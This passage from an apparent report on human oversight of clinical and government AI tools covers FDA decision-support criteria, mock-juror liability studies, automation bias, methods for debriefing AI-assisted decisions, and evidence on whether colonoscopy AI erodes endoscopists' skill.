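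The judgment concerned a score that one company sent to another, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when a hospital's own doctors use its software. In that case, the question is whether the doctors really decide. The EDPS, which says it is not interpreting the law, argues that if someone accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated. It recommends that organisations presume a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the rating.

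Frequent agreement alone can't settle whether a person decided. A judgement recorded before she saw the score would be better evidence.

### Can the professional review the basis?

In the United States, a similar question helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support from the definition in 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January.

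To escape device regulation, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results in a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

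Mammography software fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its output. A program that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings may fall outside regulation, but it would be regulated if it produced those findings from the image.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the data the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, such as missing or corrupted values. This is similar to the list of unused data suggested earlier for the sepsis tool.

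A professional also needs time to use this information. The FDA therefore considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition, and notes that automation bias grows when people have to act urgently. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may avoid the agency's oversight, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours will not. According to the National Law Review, in the 2026 text the FDA mostly drops its earlier position that time-critical software automatically fails the third condition, and considers urgency under the fourth instead.

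The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a doctor can have every document the FDA recommends and still accept the software's recommendation in five seconds. The agency says that some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design meets the condition. They would learn the most from a test that included wrong recommendations.

The third condition also has a weakness, because a list of options can steer a doctor while leaving the choice formally hers, as the poor lists in the sepsis experiment did. The FDA treats a list as support for the professional's judgement, but software that gives a single specific instruction normally counts as a device. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

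### How mock jurors judged a missed bleed

These rules mostly govern tools and organisations. An individual doctor's liability for a patient's injury is a separate matter. In both the US and Germany, the patient generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment on breach of duty. The 282 participants, acting as jurors, read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage because a radiologist missed a bleed on a scan that AI had flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after the flag, missing the bleed both times.

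Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Jurors were therefore about 40% more likely to find a breach after a single reading, a little less than the "almost 50%" in the university's announcement.

In the second version, the radiologist formed an opinion without the AI and also looked at the scan one more time. The jurors may have judged the radiologist more favorably for the independent opinion or just for the extra effort. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice after the AI's flag, would have separated the two explanations. More than half the jurors still found a breach after two readings, so reading the scan first without the AI is weak legal protection.

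AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether reading twice helps when the AI misses the abnormality. The record could even count against the radiologist. If she noted a possible bleed, saw that the software had found nothing and then cleared the scan, a lawyer could show that she was right before she deferred to the software.

In earlier experiments by the same team using the same case, jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if she had agreed with the AI. They were also more likely to side with her if they knew how often the AI was wrong. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC that people tend to think AI is more accurate than it is.

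A tool's error rate matters because a court usually sees only the case that went wrong. In the NHS study of AI as a second reader, the panels were right in about 25 of every 26 cases where they rejected the software's recall. A jury hearing one of the exceptions would learn only that the software was right and the panel wrong. Hospitals should therefore record how often their tools raise false alarms.

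### Does liability push experts to follow the AI?

In the first large test, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found little sign among 2,000 US adults that liability would discourage doctors from following AI. Legal scholars had expected that it would, because courts tend to favour standard care, which would make following an unusual recommendation risky.

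*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

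| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German adults (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

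Among US adults, matching the AI's advice added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added 0.29. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice therefore did no better than one who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice. The German physicians, who most resemble the experts a German court would appoint, judged a doctor most harshly for giving a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. German adults cared less about what the AI had recommended.

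Participants rated decisions in one invented case, and every average was above the midpoint of 4, so on the whole they found even the least popular decision fairly reasonable. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and nearly half of the US participants dropped out or failed the researchers' checks. But all three groups rated rejecting the AI's standard-care advice as less reasonable than accepting it, and a doctor who rejects such advice has to explain departing from both the AI and usual practice.

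A simple calculation shows how this could change decisions. Suppose an expert believes the AI is wrong with probability *p*. If she follows it and it is wrong, she expects to pay a personal cost *F* in blame and legal trouble. If she overrules it and it was right, she pays *O*. To protect herself, she should overrule the AI only if

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, which means *p* > *O* / (*F* + *O*)

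When wrongly overruling the AI and wrongly following it are equally bad for the person who signs off, she overrules it whenever she thinks it is probably wrong. If wrongly overruling it is three times as bad for her as wrongly following it, she needs to be more than 75% sure that it is wrong. When she is between 50% and 75% sure, she would follow advice that she believes is probably wrong.

The pressure to agree with the AI is strongest when it raises an alarm. A radiologist who rejects a correct alarm may face a jury, while one who accepts a false alarm orders another test, which few patients sue over. Grayson Baird, another of the mock-juror researchers, says that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up as a result, and that care becomes more expensive for everyone. The EDPS warns that officials may also hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it was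 right.

More deference to the AI would sometimes help patients, since clinicians in several of the datasets described earlier rejected too much good advice. But fear of a lawsuit is a poor way to encourage deference, because it also discourages doctors who have a good reason to overrule the AI. A hospital could reduce that fear by asking staff to write a short reason at the time of each override and promising to support those who gave a sensible one.

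### Whom the public blames

Patients can also blame the hospital. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on responses to injuries caused by medical care. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to consider legal action, when the care involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works.

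A second experiment compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together. In the "autonomous" version, the AI did the main task and the doctor had only limited oversight. In the "sequential" version, the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's output. In the "interactive" version, the doctor made an independent assessment and worked the AI's input into it. Participants held the hospital significantly less responsible in the interactive version and were less likely to complain.

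This fits the mock jurors' preference for a radiologist who had looked for herself. But participants reacted to a description of how the doctor worked, and the experiment didn't test whether any of the three ways of working is safer. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That description is fair if doctors assess each case independently, but if they have 20 seconds per case and usually accept the software's suggestions, it would mislead patients while protecting the hospital's reputation.

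### Who should carry the duty?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and they give the advice weight even when they are free to ignore it.

If that is so, Green argues, the rules can do harm. An agency can answer objections to a flawed tool by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and so adopt one it could not have defended on its merits. When the tool injures someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output, even though she had no realistic way to prevent the injury.

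Britain's school exams in 2020 show that oversight achieves little without power. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that there was an external advisory group, but it had no power to change the algorithm.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Allegheny County's child-protection workers often noticed when a score was too low, and German radiologists found cancers that the software had missed. Whether oversight works depends on the tool, the task and the conditions, so someone has to check in each setting. The person who signs off can't do this herself, because she doesn't see her colleagues' cases and usually doesn't see the outcomes of her own.

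Green proposes moving the duty to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve the tool.

Article 26 of the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for choosing competent overseers, supporting them and suspending a system that appears dangerous, so an organisation can't meet its duties just by adding a signature box. But the Act's two oversight articles don't require the deployer to show that its overseers catch errors. Lawmakers could require deployers to test overseers with known errors before using a tool and at intervals afterwards, and to stop relying on human review as a safeguard if the overseers miss too many. Testing would cost money, and a small hospital or council might need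 to share it with others, but the results would give a court better evidence than the one case in which a doctor disagreed with the software and was wrong.

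## How should a team debrief AI-assisted decisions and keep its skill?

A team should record what its experts thought before they saw the AI output, review both successes and failures once it knows the outcomes, and occasionally measure how well its members work without AI. People learn poorly from everyday experience because they mostly see the results of what they chose to do. It is unclear whether AI erodes skill. One colonoscopy study found a marked fall in unaided detection, and another found no significant change.

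### Why experience alone does not teach

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians treated an invented disease with an invented drug. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one the drug, and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

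In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving averages of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the others, though the correct answer for both was 50 (70 minus 20). They also rated the reliability of the AI's classification, at an average of 3.65 out of 5. The second experiment did not include this question.

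In the second experiment, 118 physicians rated a drug that did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct rating was zero, but their ratings averaged 67.6 and 47.2. The table shows roughly what a typical physician would have seen, given how often they used the drug.

| AI's label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Not treated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
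| Highly sensitive | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Less sensitive | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

A physician who remembers the patients who recovered after treatment will recall twice as many in the "highly sensitive" group. To discover that the drug is useless, she has to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but she has left only about seven in that group untreated. The label influenced whom she treated, which then produced evidence that seemed to support the label.

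The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and they may have assumed that somebody had validated the AI, so it was reasonable to follow it at first. Their final ratings are harder to excuse because they had seen 60 outcomes by then. In a real clinic, physicians have more information about each patient, but they see outcomes later and less often.

Feedback might still help when the AI also explains its answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports that only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues had conditions where people learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had 30 cases in a single session. When people received both feedback and AI explanations, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), although the estimate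 was too uncertain to exclude zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.31). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

These comparisons are between different experiments, none of which randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. But the pattern makes sense, because an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, such as that the AI tends to be wrong when it relies on a certain feature, and feedback lets people test it. The physicians treating the invented disease had feedback but no explanations, and they learned only the outcome of the choice they made.

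### What to record

Teams can't rely on memory to reconstruct what an expert thought before she saw the AI output, especially once they know how the case ended. The record below is for an invented mammogram.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Expert's judgement before seeing the AI output | Recall, for a faint density in the left breast; fairly unsure |
| AI output, software version and threshold | Score of 2 out of 10, no marks; version 3.1; flags scores of 8 or more |
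| Final decision | Clear |
| Reason for overriding the AI or changing the first judgement | "Low score, probably overlapping tissue" |
| Outcome, with its date and source | Cancer in the same place after 14 months; cancer registry |

Many systems record a reason only when someone overrides the AI. Here the radiologist set aside her own judgment in favor of the AI's output, so such a system would have recorded nothing about the most important step. The AI's version matters because the team may find that the supplier has already fixed the fault, or that a later update introduced it. The outcome needs a source because a registry entry is stronger evidence than a colleague's opinion.

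Recording all this for every case would be a burden in high-volume work. The software can fill in its own output and version, and the expert can record her first judgement with one click. The team then needs to enter more only when the expert and the AI disagree or the expert changes her mind.

### Reading the patterns

For a yes-or-no decision, each case falls into one of eight patterns, depending on whether the expert, the AI and the final decision were each right or wrong. Cases where all three were right need only an occasional look. The other seven patterns point to different problems or successes.

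| First judgement | AI output | Final decision | What to look into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Why the expert gave up a correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | What she knew that the AI did not |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Why she rejected good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | What she had overlooked, and what in the output convinced her |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Whether both relied on the same poor data |
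| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Who or what corrected them |
| Right | Right | Wrong | What went wrong later, for example in the meeting or the paperwork |

Counting the patterns matters more than analysing any one case. Take the earlier example of 100 cases, in which the expert and the AI disagree on 19, with the expert right in 7 and the AI in 12. Suppose she gives up 3 of her 7 correct answers and accepts the AI's correct answer in 6 of the 12. The final score is 83, and the 17 errors have three sources:

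- 8 cases in which both were wrong
- 6 in which she rejected correct advice
- 3 in which she followed wrong advice.

The last 3 are the most memorable, because a good doctor had the right answer and abandoned it on the AI's advice. A team that discussed only those cases might decide to trust the AI less, and would then risk more errors like the 6 that came from trusting it too little. Before changing a rule because of one bad case, the team should look up how often the same rule led to a good result.

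A reasonable decision can still turn out wrong, so a colleague should assess the case using only the information available at the time, before anyone reveals the outcome.

### When the outcome never arrives

The team often can't complete the last line of the record. Suppose software flags 100 patients for a disease, and experts accept 60 of the flags and reject 40. Tests show that 20 of the 60 patients whose flags were accepted have the disease, but nobody tests the 40 whose flags were rejected. The team finds out about all 40 flags it wrongly accepted and none of the patients it wrongly cleared. People learn from this feedback to reject more flags, whether or not they should.

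Other outcomes arrive late. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme that invites women every two years. Only 44 (37%) were found within a year of screening. A team that stopped tracking outcomes after 12 months would have counted the other 75 women as correctly cleared.

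It is safer to enter such cases as "unknown" than as "right". If a team has *r* decisions it knows were right, *w* it knows were wrong and *u* unknown, its accuracy lies somewhere between

*r* / (*r* + *w* + *u*) and (*r* + *u*) / (*r* + *w* + *u*)

If 50 cases were right, 10 were wrong and 40 are unknown, the share that were right is between 50% and 90%. Leaving out the unknown cases gives a single figure, 83%, but assumes that the unchecked cases were right as often as the checked ones.

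A team can narrow the range by linking its records to a cancer registry or by re-reading a random sample of the cases it cleared. It can also debrief twice, first within weeks, to check whether people followed the procedure and had the right data, and again once the outcomes are known. In screening, the second debrief has to wait at least one full interval between rounds, so that cancers like those the NHS panels dismissed have time to be found.

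### Fitting AI into existing reviews

Most expert teams already review some of their decisions, and adding AI to those reviews is easier than starting new ones. Some review formats have been tried with AI, but the studies below did not test whether debriefing improves an expert team's later decisions.

Hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where staff discuss deaths and complications. The team could put the record on the screen and ask what the AI output was, who saw it and when, and whether it changed anyone's mind. Because these conferences start from bad outcomes, they will rarely include cases in which the AI prevented a mistake or a doctor wisely ignored it. Adding a few randomly chosen successes to each meeting would give a fairer picture.

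Interval-cancer review is better suited to AI because it has a strict method. In the Swiss study, three radiologists re-read the old mammograms blind, as reviewers in England do, with 90 normal mammograms mixed in. If any of them found something suspicious, they discussed the case together. They concluded 37 of the 119 women should have had further tests. The software was not used in the original screening or in this review. It gave the mammograms of 19 of those 37 women a score of at least 50 out of 100.

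The software helped much less with the 82 cancers in which the radiologists saw nothing that warranted further tests, giving only 11 of them (13.4%) a score of at least 50. Subelack and colleagues report the same percentage for a reference group of women without cancer, so a score that high on one of those images was very weak evidence of cancer.

In 15 of the 37 potentially missed cases in the review, better reading would not have helped, because the programme had already sent the woman for further tests and those tests had not found the cancer. A team that compared only the radiologists with the software in its debrief would have wrongly blamed the reading instead of the further tests.

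A team also cannot count on rerunning the software later to see what it would have shown. The software could not read 123 of the 242 mammograms that the researchers wanted to analyse, because they came from older machines. A programme that uses AI should therefore save the output when it appears.

In an after-action review, a practice from the US Army, team members work out for themselves what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what to keep or change. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) reports a test of a shortened review with teams of people and robots. The replay could show how independently each robot was acting and which hazards it had detected. All the teams performed better after their review, with no significant difference between the three versions of the review. Since every team had a review, practice alone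 might explain the improvement.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that replays a mission from the viewpoints of the people and the AI agents side by side. Users can ask a language model why an agent acted as it did, such as why it continued an unnecessary task. The language model answers using documents about how the agent makes decisions and a log of events. Without a log, a language model can only produce a plausible story about another system's reasons, and the team might treat that story as a finding in its debrief.

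Performance registries follow many cases instead of examining a few. Norway's Gastronet, for example, collects data on colonoscopies, or camera examinations of the bowel. It tracks how often each doctor finds a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across. The doctor estimates the size during the examination, so the figure doesn't depend on a laboratory result. If the registry also recorded whether AI was on, it could be used to track changes in performance both with and without AI.

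Registries are better at detecting changes in a group than in one person. If an endoscopist finds a polyp in 30 of 100 colonoscopies, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period.

### Does AI make experts worse without it?

The most cited evidence that using AI erodes skill comes from four Polish centres. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that marks polyps. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%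 (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They found no significant difference between the first and last phases.

| | Poland | Norway |
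|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 with more than 1,000 and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before AI, 648 after its introduction | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal |
| Unaided work after exposure | On days when the AI was off, while the centres used it on other days | In a separate phase, after AI use had ended |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
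| Result | 28.4% → 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% → 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% → 36.3% |

The Polish study measured how doctors performed without AI while they were still using it on other days, and the Norwegian one how they performed once it was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade after the AI is removed. If so, a hospital should worry more about a day when the software fails than about its staff losing skill permanently.

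Neither study had a group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed over time could have affected the results. In Poland, the later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which would lower detection, but more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%), which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found 31% lower odds of detection after AI was introduced. But they did not know the reason for the examination in more than a third of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

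It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The endoscopists may therefore have mostly overlooked small growths, which the Norwegian measure would leave out. But advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to rule out a real loss.

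The Norwegian result also has limitations. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase began on average about two years after their first, so improvement through ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by AI. They also saw fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease at the end, and doctors found polyps less often in those patients.

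For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting rate of 28.3%, that means a final rate between about 23% and 31%. The Norwegian data could therefore fit a fall of five percentage points, and the Polish data could fit a fall of two. A modest loss is compatible with both studies, even though their headline results look contradictory.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists for three years. According to Pedersen and colleagues, it found that unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". However, doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

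The evidence is too weak to conclude that AI makes experienced doctors worse, but it is enough to justify checking. The studies also concern detection, which is only one skill, so they provide little evidence about whether a tumour board that reads AI summaries gets worse at reading files.

### Using AI to train people

Trainees may never acquire a skill that experts can lose. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both training with AI and working with it in a field experiment at West China Hospital. The 336 participants were second-year medical students with almost no experience of reading chest scans. After they all had the same one-hour lecture, half attended a 25-minute workshop in which a lecturer explained the AI's marks on ten real cases, and the other half had a workshop without AI. All of them then judged whether nodules on 30 scans were cancerous, and half of each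 group could see the AI's output.

Students gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, multiplied by their confidence from 1 to 10. Among students who took the test without AI, those who had trained with it scored 22 points higher than those who hadn't. For students who had trained without AI, seeing its output during the test added 60 points. Students who had AI in both training and the test scored highest.

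Students who had AI only in training, or only in the test, had better overall scores than students who never had it, but they caught a smaller share of the cancers. Their scores were better because they raised fewer false alarms. Only the students who had AI both times caught a larger share of the cancers and also raised fewer false alarms. A medical school that trained students with AI and then sent them to a hospital without it might produce doctors who score better on average but miss more cancers.

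Training with AI also seems to have helped students use its advice. When the AI was right, students who had trained with it rejected its answer 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who had not. When it was wrong, both groups rejected its answer about two-thirds of the time. The displays and explanations described earlier rarely made people more likely to accept good advice without also making them more likely to accept bad advice.

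The students had less than half an hour of practical training and took the test soon afterwards, so the experiment can't show how months of AI use would affect their skill. The marked images may also have been better teaching material, and an expert's marks might have worked just as well. A training programme should test its students without AI and report sensitivity separately from overall accuracy.

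### Why repeated exposure needs its own studies

As people use an AI tool, they come to trust it more or begin to ignore its alerts, and what they do without it may change as well. Most trials of AI advice treat each decision as if the expert had never used the AI before. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes from repeated use.

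They separate four effects. Suppose a group of endoscopists would find adenomas in 28% of patients if they had never used AI, 34% when they first used it, 32% after months of use, and 24% if they then lost access to it.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never | 34 − 28 = +6 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 32 − 34 = −2 |
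| Global | Long use against never | 32 − 28 = +4 |
| Skilling | AI taken away against never | 24 − 28 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If a trial reported only the global effect of +4, readers would not know that part of the initial benefit had worn off, or that the endoscopists now did worse without the AI.

Many trials would mismeasure even the global effect. A common design switches the AI on for some patients and off for others, with the same doctors treating both. If that much use were enough to change the doctors' habits, the trial would compare 32% with 24% and report a gain of 8 points, half of it because the doctors had become worse at working without AI. In general, such a trial measures the global effect minus the skilling effect, so a loss of skill makes the AI look better.

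Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning experts, not patients, at random to different schedules. They call the design a stepped double wedge. In its simplest form, it could look like this:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI |
| Late start | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Early stop | AI | AI | No AI | No AI |

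Researchers can make all four comparisons at the start of month 3. For example, the difference between the "early stop" and "never" groups is the skilling effect. In the full design, groups start and stop at different times so researchers can see how the effects develop.

Such a trial has to be large, because each group needs enough experts to average out differences between them, and a single hospital rarely has that many. The software also has to stay the same throughout, which is hard when suppliers update it every few months. Several hospitals could share a trial. A hospital on its own can at least run the software in the background during periods when experts work without AI, and save the output without showing it to anyone. It can then compare how experts handled similar cases with and without the advice.

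### What unaided practice would cost

The obvious way to preserve a skill is to practise it without AI, but patients may get worse care as a result. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, it might miss every adenoma in about 8 patients who would have had at least one found with AI.

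The risk to patients from practising without AI depends on who is practising. In Norway, AI made no measurable difference to what experienced endoscopists found, so they could probably work without it on some days at little risk. Less experienced endoscopists found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and 39.5% with it. Unaided practice is riskiest for the patients of trainees, who also need it most. A supervisor could reduce that risk by watching the AI's marks on a second screen while the trainee works from one without them.

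Doing some work unaided may not be enough to preserve skill either. In the months after the Polish centres introduced AI, they still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it, and unaided detection fell anyway, though AI may not have caused the fall. Endoscopists may also need feedback, because one who overlooks an adenoma without AI usually doesn't find out.

Old cases with known answers provide that feedback without putting a patient at risk. A radiologist who spends 30 seconds on each could read 20 old mammograms in ten minutes a month and see straight away which cancers she had missed. Experts can also practise on live cases by recording a first judgement before they see the AI output, then using the AI as a check. This works for images and written files, but in endoscopy the software's marks appear as the endoscopist moves the camera, so she has no separate first judgement to record.

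Whatever form the practice takes, the hospital should measure how well its staff work before it switches the AI on, because afterwards it can no longer observe experts who have never used the software.
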